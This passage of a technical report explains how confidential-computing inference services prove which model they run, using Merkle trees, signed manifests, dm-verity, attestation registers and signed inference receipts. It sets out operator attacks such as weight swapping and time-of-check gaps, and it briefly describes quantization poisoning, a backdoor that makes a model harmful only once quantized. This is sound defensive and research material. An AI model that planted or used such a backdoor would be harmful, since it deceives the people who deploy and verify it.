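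A block tree automatically covers the files' names, order and sizes, because the disk image contains the file system's records. But two parties get the same root only if they build identical images, so Tinfoil downloads one exact version from Hugging Face, checks the files against the site's checksums, puts the directories into a standard arrangement and writes a read-only image. Block trees are also a poor way to disclose a single component. A tokenizer can span thousands of blocks, and the customer would need the file system's records to know that those blocks were the tokenizer. The tree doesn't cover a system prompt that arrives over the network and is never written to the disk.

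### Signed lists of files

Model publishers mostly use a simpler structure, a list of files with a hash for each and one signature over the whole list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main format of this kind, which comes from a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. The format works with ordinary certificates, bare keys or the short-lived certificates that Sigstore issues.

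To sign a model, the software hashes each file, writes the paths and hashes into a *manifest*, and signs the manifest. To verify the model, the recipient checks the signature, hashes the files on disk, and compares their paths and hashes with those in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with a small IBM model. Deleting the model's configuration file makes verification fail, even though every remaining file is genuine.

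Separate signatures on each file would not have revealed the deletion. They would also let a user combine files from different releases, such as old weights with a new tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat also objects to signing the model as one block, because a recipient who needs only one file would have to download and hash everything. A manifest avoids these problems. Someone who wants only the tokenizer can check the manifest's signature and then hash that one file.

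The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends the OpenSSF format. The coalition is an industry project under the standards organisation OASIS, but the paper is not on a standards track. It reports that NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. The paper also suggests an optional step of computing a root hash over the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the whole model by one value.

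A valid signature shows who published the files and that they have not changed since, but not that a particular server is running them. In Tinfoil's threat model, a malicious hypervisor can also change the disk after the recipient has checked the signature and before the serving program reads the weights. A block tree catches this change because it is checked during the read.

### Choosing a design

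| Design | What each hash covers | What it allows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree over components | One file or setting | Proving one component while withholding the others | Someone must define the components and their encoding |
| Tree over disk blocks | 4,096 bytes of a disk image | Checking data on every read | A different disk layout gives a different root |
| Signed list of files | One file, or part of one | Simple publication under the publisher's name | Detects changes only when someone runs the check |

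An operator can combine these designs, for example by downloading a model with a signed list and serving it from a disk with a block tree. The list's hashes and the tree's root are unrelated numbers, so a verifier can't compare them directly. Somebody has to rebuild the disk image from the signed files and confirm that it produces the same root.

A single hash is enough if the verifier only compares one value with a reference value, for example when a hospital has approved one fixed release and accepts a server only if the model's hash matches. A SHA-256 hash over all the files in canonical form detects a change as reliably as a Merkle root does, and is easier to specify. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts a single hash for small models.

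A plain hash is awkward when the parts have different owners or change at different times. The operator would have to rehash all 140 GB after editing one sentence of the system prompt. An auditor allowed to see the tokenizer but not the weights could not check even the tokenizer. A server would also have to read the entire model before it could verify the first block.

### How long hashing takes

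Each step of SHA-256 depends on the previous result, so extra processor cores can't speed up the hashing of one long file. The leaves of a Merkle tree are independent, so many cores can hash them at the same time. A manifest likewise allows separate files to be hashed in parallel, and the Coalition for Secure AI proposes hashing portions of very large files separately.

Tinfoil has published times for building its disk images. They include writing the image as well as hashing it.

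| Model | Size | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The two larger models took about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, the 140 GB model above would take a little over three minutes, once per release.

Checking has a larger effect each time a server starts. In Tinfoil's measurements of its own product, loading from a fast solid-state disk, with none of the data already in memory, took about 80% longer with dm-verity. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to reduce this delay and credits it with a 35% improvement in such reads. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity neither checks them nor slows inference.

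Two research projects move the hashing to the GPU. *Sentry* (2025) reports that building a SHA-256 Merkle tree on a GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast as on a CPU. The range is wide partly because speed depends on the tree's layout. Hashing each layer separately was slow for ResNet152, which has many layers. ResNet152 and VGG19, another model in the test, are image classifiers with fewer than 150 million parameters, so the speedups may not carry over to large language models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) handles models that don't fit in GPU memory by hashing them in pieces and building the tree as the pieces arrive. If an attested server used GPU hashing, the verifier would also need evidence about the GPU and the hashing program, since either could produce a false root.

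### What happens when the model changes

A new root shows that some bytes changed. It doesn't show whether the model behaves differently.

Replacing the adapter in the eight-component example changes h7, h78, h5678 and the root. The hash over the four weight shards, h1234, stays the same, so a verifier can confirm that the base weights are the approved ones and examine only the adapter. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* proposes that a provider with fifty adapters for one base model hash the base once and reuse the result.

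When a second adapter is added as a ninth component, the rules in *RFC 9162* split the nine items into eight and one, so the new root is H( 0x01 || old root || h9 ). A verifier who knows the old root needs only h9 to confirm that none of the first eight components changed. This works only if the new component goes at the end of the list. If the parties sort components by name, it may land in the middle and shift the others.

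An operator can also merge an adapter into the base model by computing *W* + *BA* and saving the result as new weights. The adapter is then no longer a separate component, and the hashes of the affected shards change.

Quantizing a model changes nearly every byte of its weight files, so all four shard hashes change, and usually the configuration's hash does too. The new hashes have no visible relation to the old ones, so a verifier can't distinguish an honest quantized copy from a different model from the roots alone. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore requires a new signature for every quantized, fine-tuned or retrained version.

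An operator may re-shard a model by dividing the same weights into eight files instead of four, perhaps to suit a different storage system. The model still computes exactly the same answers, but the leaves change, and so does the root. A block tree has the same weakness, because moving data changes the contents of the blocks.

Hashing each *tensor*, a named array of weights within the model, would avoid the problem, since a tensor's values don't depend on which file holds them. Sigstore names tensors as a possible unit, but version 1.1.1 of its library supports only whole files and parts of files. *XET* (2026), an Internet-Draft, sets the boundaries of variable-size chunks based on the data itself, so they mostly stay in place when someone modifies a file. This lets a storage service recognise data it already holds, even in a different file. A re-sharded model would still get a new root,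 because its files differ from the originals.

### A signed link from a quantized model to its original

The hashes can't show that one model came from another, so somebody has to sign a statement that it did. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for this statement. It is an individual Internet-Draft by one author at the company CyberSecAI, and it expired on 2 October 2026. Its intended status is "Standards Track", but the IETF has not adopted it, and the draft names no implementation.

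The draft defines a chain of signed records for training data, weights, quantization, deployment and answers. Each record contains a hash of the one before it. For large models, the signer hashes each layer's weights separately with SHA-256, builds a Merkle tree over those hashes and puts the root hash in the weight record.

Hashing by layer should make the root independent of sharding, but the draft doesn't specify how to order the tensors or encode their values. For training data it adopts the tree rules of *RFC 6962*, the predecessor of *RFC 9162*, but it doesn't specify whether the same rules apply to the weights. Two programmers could therefore follow the draft correctly and compute different roots for the same model. The weight record also omits the tokenizer, the chat template and the system prompt.

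When a developer quantizes the model, the software produces a record with these main contents:

- the hash and signature of the original weights
- the quantization method and the hash of the quantized file
- the name of the quantization tool and a hash of its program file
- for each layer, the hashes before and after quantization, the largest absolute error and the mean squared error

The errors measure how much rounding changed the weights. In the draft's example, the largest error in one layer is 0.0012 and the mean squared error is 0.00003. Sharif recommends that implementers set a maximum error for each quantization method and reject models that exceed it. An unusually high error in one layer could mean that someone altered that layer during quantization.

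A verifier that has both sets of weights can recompute the hashes and the errors, but one that has only the record has to trust that the signer reported them correctly. Someone could also use the tool's hash to confirm they have the same tool, then run it on the original weights and compare the output. However, methods such as GPTQ and AWQ also use sample data to decide how to round, and the example record doesn't identify that data.

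The error limits are weaker against *quantization poisoning*, an attack listed in the draft in which a model behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantized. The draft quotes a success rate of 88.7% from 2025 research but doesn't name the study. An attacker who controls the original weights can choose them so that ordinary rounding produces the harmful version. The rounding errors would then look normal, the record would be accurate, and every signature would be valid. Someone would have to test the quantized model to detect the attack.

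## How is the model root hash tied to the hardware evidence?

A model root hash identifies a set of files, but it doesn't show that any server has loaded them. To tie the hash to a running machine, software whose measurement is in the quote must either check the files against the hash or compute a hash of them that the quote includes.

Engineers can tie the root hash to the hardware evidence by fixing it in the machine's measured configuration, storing a list of file hashes in a measured container image, recording the model's hash in a runtime register, or placing it in the report data. A server that holds the expected hash in advance can refuse to load the wrong model, but one that only records a hash will run any model, so the verifier has to compare the recorded hash with the expected one.

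### A root hash in the measured configuration

Tinfoil uses this design with Modelwrap, its tool for building a block tree over a model's disk image. The launch measurement can include the root hash and the code that checks the disk against that hash, but not the weights themselves.

The root hash goes into a public file called `tinfoil-config.yml`. Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives an entry for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which looks like this with the long values shortened:

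```
name: "gemma-4-31b-it"
repo: "google/gemma-4-31B-it@419b2efe..."
mpk:  "0900ca6b..._62578683904_59fe9787-..."
```

The second line names one exact version on Hugging Face. The third contains the root hash, the size of the data in bytes and an identifier for the image. The size comes to 15,277,999 blocks of 4,096 bytes. The same file lists the container images to run and the command that starts the serving program.

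Tinfoil's documentation describes how this file controls what the server can load:

1. The operator commits the file to a public repository and tags a release. A GitHub workflow builds the virtual machine image, works out the measurements it should produce, and adds a signed record of them to Sigstore's transparency log.
2. The host starts the virtual machine. The kernel command line, a string of settings that the kernel reads at startup, contains the SHA-256 hash of the configuration file. The measurements in the quote cover this string.
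3. Startup code inside the virtual machine hashes the configuration file on the disk and compares the result with the hash on the command line.
4. The startup code passes the root hash to dm-verity and mounts the model disk as read-only.
5. The serving program loads the weights, and dm-verity checks each block against the root during the read.
6. Before sending a request, the customer's software verifies the quote, compares its measurements with the signed record, and confirms that the encrypted connection uses the key in the quote.

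Tinfoil's blog post describes a slightly shorter chain, in which the command line contains the root hash itself. In both arrangements, changing the root hash changes the measurement.

If a dishonest host alters the weights on the disk, the blocks no longer match the hash tree. If it also replaces the tree, the new tree has a different root. If it writes the new root into the configuration file, the file no longer matches the hash on the command line. If it then changes the command line, the quote contains a measurement that the customer's software doesn't accept.

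*Building Trust into OS images for Confidential Containers* (2024) demonstrates a failed read by changing the text in a file from "CoCo" to "DoCo" directly on an operating system disk image, leaving the hash tree and root unchanged. The disk still opens with dm-verity and mounts as usual, but when a program tries to read the altered file, the read fails and the kernel logs the error.

An altered block of weights would cause the same error while the serving program loaded the model. The program could not finish loading, so customers would find the server unavailable instead of getting answers from altered weights.

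The host also controls the disk's header, from which dm-verity normally reads the block size, the hash function and the amount of data. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) describes a version of the tool that ignores the header. It takes the amount of data from the published configuration and uses fixed values for the hash function and the block size. It also derives a *salt* from the model's name and version. dm-verity hashes these extra bytes along with every block, so identical files from differently named repositories have different roots.

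The customer still has to trust the measured firmware, kernel, startup code and serving program, because dm-verity checks only the disk it controls. If the serving program fetched an adapter over the network or read one from a writable disk, nothing would check that adapter against the root hash. Tinfoil offers optional encrypted writable volumes. The measurement does not cover their contents, and the host can restore an older copy of them.

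The start command gives the path of the model disk, which contains the root hash. A separate option sets the model name shown to users, and the operator can choose any name. A configuration could therefore pair the label "gemma-4-31b-it" with the path of a smaller model. Anyone who compared the path in the published file with the expected root hash would notice the mismatch, but a customer who read only the label would miss it.

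A related Linux kernel feature, fs-verity, builds a separate Merkle tree for each file. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, any read of corrupted data then fails, even when a program maps the file into memory. This could suit a server that combines components from several publishers. Measured software would first have to compare each file's hash with an expected value, because a replacement file can have a valid tree of its own.

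### File hashes in an attested container image

In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues at Acompany (2026) check the model with an ordinary program instead of the kernel. Their prototype, CORDE, is mainly for logging every piece of user data that leaves a confidential AI service. They ran it on Microsoft's cloud with Qwen3-32B.

The container image for CORDE's inference service holds the model's expected version and a hash of each model file. The attestation quote covers the virtual machine image and a configuration that fixes the hashes of the container images, their startup commands and the directories they can use. A quote with the right measurements therefore commits the server to one list of file hashes, although the model files arrive separately.

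At startup, a loader hashes the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration, and allows the serving program vLLM to load the model only if the hashes match the list. CORDE also checks the GPU's evidence before vLLM starts. The customer verifies one quote and relies on the measured software for both checks.

This method doesn't need a Merkle tree or a special disk format, and a developer can add it to an existing container with a short program. However, the loader has to read the whole model before vLLM can start. Shiina and colleagues report that CORDE made tasks 0.44% slower on average, but that figure measures the logging of disclosures and doesn't include the time taken by the model check.

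The main weakness, as with a signed list of files, is the time between the check and the load. Suppose the files are on a disk that the host provides:

1. The loader reads the weights and finds that their hash is correct.
2. The host replaces some of the blocks on the disk.
3. vLLM opens the same file, reads the altered blocks and loads them into the GPU.

Every program in this example worked as intended, and the quote is valid. The attack works because the loader and vLLM read the file separately, and the host can return different data each time.

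To prevent it, the loader can copy the files into the virtual machine's protected memory, hash that copy, and have vLLM load the same copy. CORDE's inference containers use temporary storage in memory to keep user data off the host's disks, but the paper doesn't specify whether the model files are stored there too. They would fit, since a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 64 GB and the test machine had 320 GiB of memory. Until the location is known, we can conclude only that the files were correct when the loader read them, which is a weaker claim than Tinfoil's.

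### A hash in a runtime register

With a runtime register, the server doesn't need an expected hash at all. The loader hashes whatever model it finds and extends a register with the result. On an Intel processor, each extension takes a 48-byte value, so a loader with a 32-byte root could first hash it with SHA-384. If the register starts at zero, its new value is:

RTMR3 = SHA384( 0 || SHA384(root) )

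This encoding is an example, not a standard. A verifier that knows the approved root can compute the same value and compare it with the register in the quote.

If the server later switches to a second model and the loader records it, the register can't return to the value for the first model alone until the machine restarts. To learn which models produced the final value, a verifier needs an ordered list of the extensions. An untrusted host can supply that list, because only the true list reproduces the register's value.

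*TDX and Guest Images* describes a similar use of the register on Intel TDX in COCOON, a system for running confidential GPU workloads with payments through the TON blockchain. COCOON's startup program hashes a directory of settings and extends RTMR3 with the hash. After deriving a storage key, it extends RTMR3 again with a fixed marker for the end of initialization. A quote generated before the second extension has a different RTMR3 value, so a verifier can tell whether initialization had finished.

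The hash covers COCOON's settings, but the document doesn't claim that it covers a model. The hash also excludes a directory of values that change often, including the addresses from which the machine downloads models. COCOON argues that these values can't affect security or correctness. For a download address, that is true only if measured code compares the downloaded file with a fixed hash. The document describes no such comparison, although COCOON may make one elsewhere. Without it, an operator could point the server to another model without changing any register.

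Sokolov's emulated experiment reserved a register for the model. Sokolov suggests that real systems could build on Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, a kernel feature that hashes files when programs open them and can record the hashes in a security chip.

A register helps only if the measured loader always records the model before using it. If a later program loads an adapter without extending the register, the quote will not change. The host can also alter the disk between hashing and loading, as in the vLLM example, unless the loader hashes the copy in protected memory. On AMD, this design would need a virtual Trusted Platform Module.

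### A hash in the report data

The loader can instead put the model's hash into the report data when it requests a quote. The field has room for one hash that covers the nonce and the connection key, followed by the model root:

report data = SHA256( nonce || public key ) || root

The verifier recomputes the first half and compares the second half with the approved root. This works on both Intel and AMD processors. The nonce shows only that the quote is new. The software may have hashed the model files hours earlier and copied the saved result into the quote.

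In another version, the report data covers a public key, and the model's hash is not in the quote. The software uses the matching private key to sign a statement about the model or to send one over an encrypted connection. COCOON and Tinfoil already tie their connection keys to a quote. CORDE uses such a connection to tell each customer which disclosure log the service writes to. The customer relies on the answer because the quote identifies the software that sent it. A server could report its model root the same way, along with a list of components too long for the 64 bytes of report data.

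In both versions, the processor signs the report data without interpreting it. Suppose an approved virtual machine image lets the operator run a maintenance script from an unmeasured disk, and the script can request quotes. The script could copy the approved root from the developer's website into the report data while the server ran a different model. Intel's or AMD's signature would be genuine, and the measurements would match the approved image.

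The same script could extend an empty register with the approved root. It could not undo an extension that the measured loader had already made, so a register gives some protection against programs that start later. The report data field gives no such protection, because the software sets the whole field anew for each quote. The verifier needs to know that the measured system lets only the model loader fill in the field or use the private key. The quote's format does not show this, so someone has to read the source code.

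### Enforced and reported hashes

A hash is *enforced* if measured code stops the server from loading files that don't match it. It is *reported* if the software passes on the hash and leaves the decision to the verifier. Tinfoil and CORDE enforce their hashes. Putting a hash in a register or in report data only reports it, unless the operator adds another control.

| Location of the hash | When someone checks it | Code to trust | Effect of a mismatch | Gap between check and use |
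|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured configuration | On every disk read | Firmware, kernel, startup code, serving program | The read fails and the model doesn't load | None for the model disk; files from elsewhere go unchecked |
| Container image | Once, before serving starts | The same, plus the loader | The serving program doesn't start | The host may alter files on its own disk before the second read |
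| Runtime register | When the verifier examines the quote | The same, plus the loader | The server keeps running, and the register differs from the expected value | The second read, and later loads that no program records |
| Report data | When the verifier examines the quote | The same, plus whatever controls requests for quotes | The server keeps running, and the reported hash differs from the expected value | The second read, and reuse of an old hash |

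None of these methods checks the weights again once they are in GPU memory.

A verifier has to check more when the hash is reported than when it is enforced. With an enforced hash, the measurements of the approved machine already commit it to one model, so comparing the measurements is enough. If the hash is only reported, the measurements can be correct even when the model is wrong, so the verifier must also compare the reported hash with the approved root. A customer whose software omits that step will accept any model that the approved server can load.

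Enforcement still depends on someone checking the quote, because a host can start a different virtual machine that has no dm-verity and no loader. That machine will answer requests normally, and only its measurements will show that it is different.

An operator can enforce a reported hash by making access to a key depend on it. COCOON derives its storage key from the launch measurement and the registers, so a machine with different settings gets a different key and can't read data the first machine stored. NVIDIA also ties the key for the encrypted weights to the machine's measurements. Under NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the operator has to approve the new measurements after a change to the boot software before the keys become available again. Neither document lists a model root among the values that control the key. If a register contained the root, a key service could withhold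 the customer's data from any server whose root was not on an approved list.

Enforcement makes it slower to change models. To update a model under Tinfoil's scheme, the operator prepares the new version, replaces two values in the configuration, publishes a release and deploys it. A loader that reports hashes can switch models on the same machine image, which is useful for a platform whose customers supply their own models, but every verifier then needs a current list of approved root hashes.

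Another weakness of a reported hash is that the software may have copied it from a settings file that came with the model files instead of computing it from them. The quote would be the same in both cases, so a verifier would need the source code to tell which had happened.

### Where the expected root comes from

A verifier must get the expected root from a source other than the server it is checking, because a dishonest operator can supply a root that matches. Ideally, the verifier computes the root itself. Anyone can run Modelwrap on the Hugging Face version named in Tinfoil's configuration and compare the resulting root with the published one.

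To keep the disk images identical, Tinfoil gives each disk layout a number and never changes a layout after publishing it. The tool also runs inside a fixed container with exact versions of the file system software. Outside the container, the same files may produce a different root because the result depends on the locally installed tools.

Outsiders can't rebuild a private model, so they have to rely on the owner or an auditor to tell them what the root represents. They can still confirm that the root hasn't changed from one day to the next. The owner can also encrypt the disk and give the key only to an attested machine, which hides the weights from Tinfoil.

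Most customers will not rebuild a 60 GB model, so they rely on signed releases and the transparency log. According to Tinfoil's documentation, a log entry shows which program GitHub built and what measurements it should produce, but not that the program matches the published source code. Tinfoil makes its virtual machine image reproducible so that an auditor can check the match separately. The log also records bad releases. If Tinfoil published a release with a different model, the entry would still be valid, and someone would have to notice the change.

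In Tinfoil's own inference service, the customer's software checks a router, and the router checks the server that runs the model. Tinfoil says that checking the router is enough, because the router's measured code checks the server. That code fixes which repository belongs to each model name, but it accepts the repository's latest release. A new release could therefore change the model root without changing the router's measurement.

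The change would appear in the public log. The router also publishes the release and expected measurement for every model it serves, which customers can read over the verified connection. A hospital that had approved a particular root would need to compare them with its own records. Tinfoil has a test version of a feature that lets customers accept only a chosen release.

Shiina and colleagues leave the trusted publication of reference values outside the scope of CORDE. They suggest a transparency log like the one for Apple's Private Cloud Compute and expect users to review the source code or rely on an auditor.

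A list of expected hashes also has to identify which register each one belongs to. COCOON's kernel measures the initial file system into RTMR2. In the confidential computing software dstack, the kernel and initial file system go into RTMR1, according to a zkSecurity report. Both systems run on Intel TDX, so a verifier can't tell what a value covers from the register number alone.

### Standard formats for reference values and measurements

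The IETF has been working on a common format, called CoRIM, for publishing reference values. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a compact file in which a supplier lists, and can sign, the values a verifier should expect. The draft also describes how a verifier combines several such files with the evidence from a machine.

Different suppliers can each describe the part they know best. For attested inference, Intel or AMD could publish reference values for the firmware, the operator could publish those for the virtual machine image, and the model's developer could publish the root hash. The verifier would then not rely on the operator for all its reference values. This example applies the format to AI models and does not come from the draft.

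CoRIM is not yet a standard, but it is intended to become a Proposed Standard. Version 12, dated 1 November 2026, is in last call in the IETF's attestation working group, the final round of comments before the group sends a document on for approval. Fioccola (2026) reviewed version 09 in *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review* and asked for some minor concerns to be resolved before publication. The draft includes a section on CoRIM's implementation in Veraison, an open source verifier.

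A second format is further along and covers the machine's side of the exchange. *EAT Measured Component* (Frost, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines how an Entity Attestation Token describes one measured item, such as firmware, a program or data in a file system. The IESG, the steering group that approves IETF standards, announced the format's approval on 20 February (*Protocol Action*, 2026). The final text appeared on the standards track in July 2026 as *RFC 10013* (Frost and colleagues, 2026). The IESG notice also mentions an implementation in Veraison's token library.

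A January draft of the format lists the following fields. The right-hand column shows how a server might use them for the Gemma model, though neither the draft nor Tinfoil gives this example.

| Field | Required? | Possible value for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | gemma-4-31b-it |
| Version | No | The Hugging Face version identifier |
| Value, either raw or as a hash | Yes | The model root hash |
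| Hash algorithm | If the value is a hash | SHA-256 |
| Authorities | No | The public key of the developer that signed the model |
| Flags | No | 64 bits whose meaning the parties define |

These fields don't record the block size, the salt or the order of the files, so a verifier would need a separate agreement on how to build the tree. The standard fields also don't indicate whether the server enforced the hash or only reported it. The parties could agree to use one of the flags for this, but the flag would be another claim by the server's software, so the verifier would have to know from the measurements that the software sets it truthfully.

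## How is a single answer tied to the attested model?

A quote that covers the model root hash contains nothing about individual questions or answers, so the server could still send some requests to a different model. To tie an answer to the attested machine, a provider can let the client open an encrypted channel that ends inside that machine, or it can issue a signed *inference receipt* with each answer. The channel is evidence only for the client who uses it, but an auditor can also check a receipt months later.

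### An encrypted channel into the attested machine

In Cohere, Tinfoil and CORDE, the hardware signature covers a connection key. According to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026), once the client has verified the quote, the two sides agree on session keys and use them to encrypt the request and the answer. Only the holder of the matching private key can complete the key exchange.

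The private key stays in the attested machine's protected memory, so an answer that decrypts correctly came from the measured software. The client still has to confirm from the source code that this software runs the model itself and doesn't forward the request.

The encrypted channel doesn't let a client prove to anyone else what the server answered. Suppose a hospital asks for a drug's maximum daily dose, acts on the answer and later blames the provider. Showing a regulator the quote and a recording of the encrypted session wouldn't prove that the provider sent that answer. Both sides hold the same session keys, so the hospital could have encrypted an invented answer itself. A receipt avoids this problem because only the server holds the signing key.

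### What a receipt contains

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, specifies a receipt for one request and one response. Version 02 is an individual Internet-Draft dated 5 July 2026, with "Informational" as its intended status. Its author works at the company Cyntrisec, and the IETF has not adopted it. (MAI-1, a scheme that grades attestation evidence, has its own decision receipts.)

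After each answer, the attested software writes a receipt in a compact binary format and signs it with an Ed25519 key. A receipt has 16 required claims and two optional ones, and is usually smaller than 1 KB. If the hospital asked about paracetamol and the model answered "4 grams", the receipt might contain these invented values, with the long ones shortened.

```
issuer                 example-provider
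issued at              13 July 2026, 12:00:00 UTC
receipt ID             7f3a91c2...
profile                AIR version 1
nonce                  c41e0b77...            (optional)
model ID               gemma-4-31b-it
model version          1.0
model hash             91d05e3c...
model hash scheme      sha256-manifest        (optional)
request hash           5be2a840...
response hash          08fa6d19...
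attestation doc hash   e7c92f54...
measurements           MRTD 3a10..., RTMR0 b8c4..., RTMR1 62ef...
policy version         policy-2026.07
sequence number        118
execution time         2140 ms
peak memory            71200 MB
security mode          production

signature              4c9be1f0...
```

The request and response hashes are SHA-256 hashes of the exact bytes. The attestation document hash identifies the raw quote, which the verifier has to obtain separately. The measurements are copies of the registers in that quote.

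The model hash scheme records how the software computed the model hash. AIR allows three schemes. "sha256-single" hashes one weight file, and "sha256-concat" joins several weight files in order of name and hashes the result. "sha256-manifest" hashes a list of files and their hashes, which can include the tokenizer and configuration. None of them is a Merkle tree, and implementers may not add other schemes. A server could still put a model root hash in the model hash field and omit the scheme. A verifier could then compare it with a known root, but the receipt would not specify how to recompute it.

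These hashes may not cover the system prompt. The request hash covers the request as the server's software defines it, and that definition may leave out text the provider adds. Tsyrulnikov lists separate hashes for the system prompt and for retrieved documents as possible additions to a later version.

Anyone who sees the receipt can guess a short answer such as "4 grams" and test the guess against the hash, as with a short system prompt. Adding secret random bytes before hashing also prevents this for answers, but then a person who has only the answer can't check it against the hash.

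### How the signing key is bound to the hardware

Anyone can generate a key and sign a correctly formatted receipt. The attested software therefore generates its key inside the TEE and has the hardware sign a quote that covers it. On Intel TDX, the draft gives this construction:

report data = SHA512( label || platform || version || channel key || receipt key || nonce || other evidence )

The label is a fixed string that separates this use of the hash from others. A length precedes each field except the version, which has a fixed size, and the last field, which begins with a one-byte flag. The resulting hash fills all 64 bytes of the report data. The verifier recomputes it from the separate values and compares it with the quote. Because the hash covers the channel key and the receipt key, one quote can support both the encrypted channel and the receipts.

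On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines, the software puts the receipt key in the user data field of a document that Amazon's security module signs. On either platform, the key may sign only AIR receipts. If the server also used it for logins or logs, an attacker might be able to present one of those signatures as a receipt.

### Four layers of verification

The draft puts the checks on the receipt in four layers, and a failure in any layer ends the process.

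1. *Structure.* The verifier checks the outer format, the size and the name of the signature algorithm.
2. *Signature.* It checks the signature with the receipt key. It may not read any claim before this succeeds.
3. *Claims.* It confirms that every required claim is present, that the hashes have the right length, and that there are no unknown or duplicate claims.
4. *Policy.* It compares the nonce, time, model hash and platform with the values it expects, and looks for a receipt ID that it has seen before. Each verifier chooses which of these checks to make.

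These layers show only that the holder of some key signed a well-formed receipt with acceptable values. To conclude that the receipt came from a TEE, the verifier must also obtain and verify the quote and match it to the attestation document hash. It then looks for the receipt key in the quote, compares the registers byte for byte, and checks the firmware version and debug setting. Tsyrulnikov requires every verifier to report which of the two conclusions it reached.

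The table applies these checks to the hospital's receipt, assuming that the hospital sent a nonce.

| What a dishonest operator does | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Changes the answer to "8 grams" and leaves the receipt alone | Recomputing the response hash from the answer |
| Changes the answer and the response hash in the receipt | Layer 2, signature |
| Sends an old receipt in reply to a new nonce | Layer 4, nonce |
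| Sends an old receipt with the new nonce written into it | Layer 2, signature |
| Signs with another key, while the hospital uses the attested one | Layer 2, signature |
| Signs with another key and persuades the hospital to use it too | Finding the receipt key in the quote |

The attacks in the first and last rows pass all four layers. A program that ran only those layers would report a valid receipt beside the altered dose. The hospital's software has to hash the answer itself before reformatting it for display, because a changed line break would give a different hash.

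Only the party that sent a nonce can be sure it was fresh. An auditor reading the receipt a year later can't tell whether the hospital chose the nonce or the server invented it. The time in the receipt isn't independent evidence either, because it comes from the server's own clock.

### What the signature does not establish

The signature proves that a claim came from the software, but not that the claim is true. Tsyrulnikov therefore sorts all 18 claims by how an outsider could confirm them.

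| Class | Claims | How to confirm them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-asserted | The other 12, including time, model ID and security mode | No outside evidence exists |
| Externally corroborable | Nonce, model hash, request hash, response hash | Compare them with values or files that the relying party already has |
| Attestation-corroborable | Attestation document hash, measurements | Compare them with a verified quote |

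For example, a verifier cannot rely on the value "production" in the security mode field, because a dishonest server can write it too. The field helps only when an honest test server writes "evaluation" and verifiers reject its receipts. An early version of the Entity Attestation Token had a claim in which a device stated its own security level, and the IETF working group removed it for the same reason.

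The externally corroborable class includes claims of unequal strength. A response hash that matches the hospital's copy of the answer shows that the receipt is about that answer, but a model hash that matches the approved value shows only that the software recorded that value. The draft states that a valid model hash does not prove that the server loaded or ran those files. It is a reported hash unless measured code also enforces it. Even an honest server may quantize the weights after loading them, so the model that runs can differ from the hashed files.

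The measurements have a similar weakness on Intel processors. AIR requires MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1 but makes RTMR2 and RTMR3 optional, and the sample receipt omits them. If a server records its model in RTMR3, a receipt without that register can still pass every comparison. The verifier has to require the register that identifies the software or model being checked.

Version 1 receipts contain no evidence about GPUs. A server with an H100 can issue receipts, but they cover only the CPU side, and the draft forbids presenting them as proof that the GPU was in confidential mode. A verifier therefore needs separate GPU evidence from the same machine.

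The quote usually dates from when the software started. A receipt therefore shows that a key from an attested machine signed the claims, but not that the hardware was in the same state when the model answered. A verifier also can't tell whether a set of receipts is complete, because sequence numbers restart with the software and an operator can withhold the latest receipts without leaving a gap in the numbering. A transparency log would independently record the time and order of submitted receipts, but it can't reveal a receipt that the operator never submitted.

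Cyntrisec built a demonstration version in Rust and tested it in February 2026 on Nitro Enclaves, on Google's Intel TDX machines and on a Google machine with an H100. Only the Nitro version completes the chain from receipt to hardware. On Google's machines, the receipt refers to a quote made at startup, while a different attestation covers the receipt key. The draft excludes this arrangement from claims about TEEs. The complete chain has therefore run only on an Amazon m6i server, which has no GPU. The draft lists a second verifier, in Python, but the same company wrote it.

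### Many answers under one signature

A provider that answers thousands of requests per second can reduce the work of producing evidence by signing answers in batches. The server builds a Merkle tree over the receipts and signs only the root, and each customer gets the signed root and an inclusion proof. But the customer has to wait for the batch to close, and AIR version 1 doesn't support receipts that cover more than one answer.

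*Dropbear* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2022) used signed Merkle trees in this way before confidential GPUs were on the market. The research system sent each request to servers belonging to several model owners. If two thirds of the servers agreed that the results were close enough, the client received an "inference certificate", assembled from signed trees of results and messages about the agreement. The system handled nearly 800 requests per second with image classifiers, on 16 machines with 32 GPUs. The client could check the signatures and find its own request in the certificate, so it didn't need to trust the program that assembled the certificate. Dropbear relies on agreement between competing owners instead of a TEE, so it works only if several owners offer equivalent models.

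For a language model, batching saves little time if the server already has an attested signing key. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) reports about 0.1 milliseconds for a signature inside a TEE, so signing 1,000 answers separately would take about a tenth of a second. Hardware evidence from the CPU and GPU took 3.2 to 4.7 milliseconds, so batching matters more when a scheme needs a fresh quote for each signature.

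### A log whose root travels in an access token

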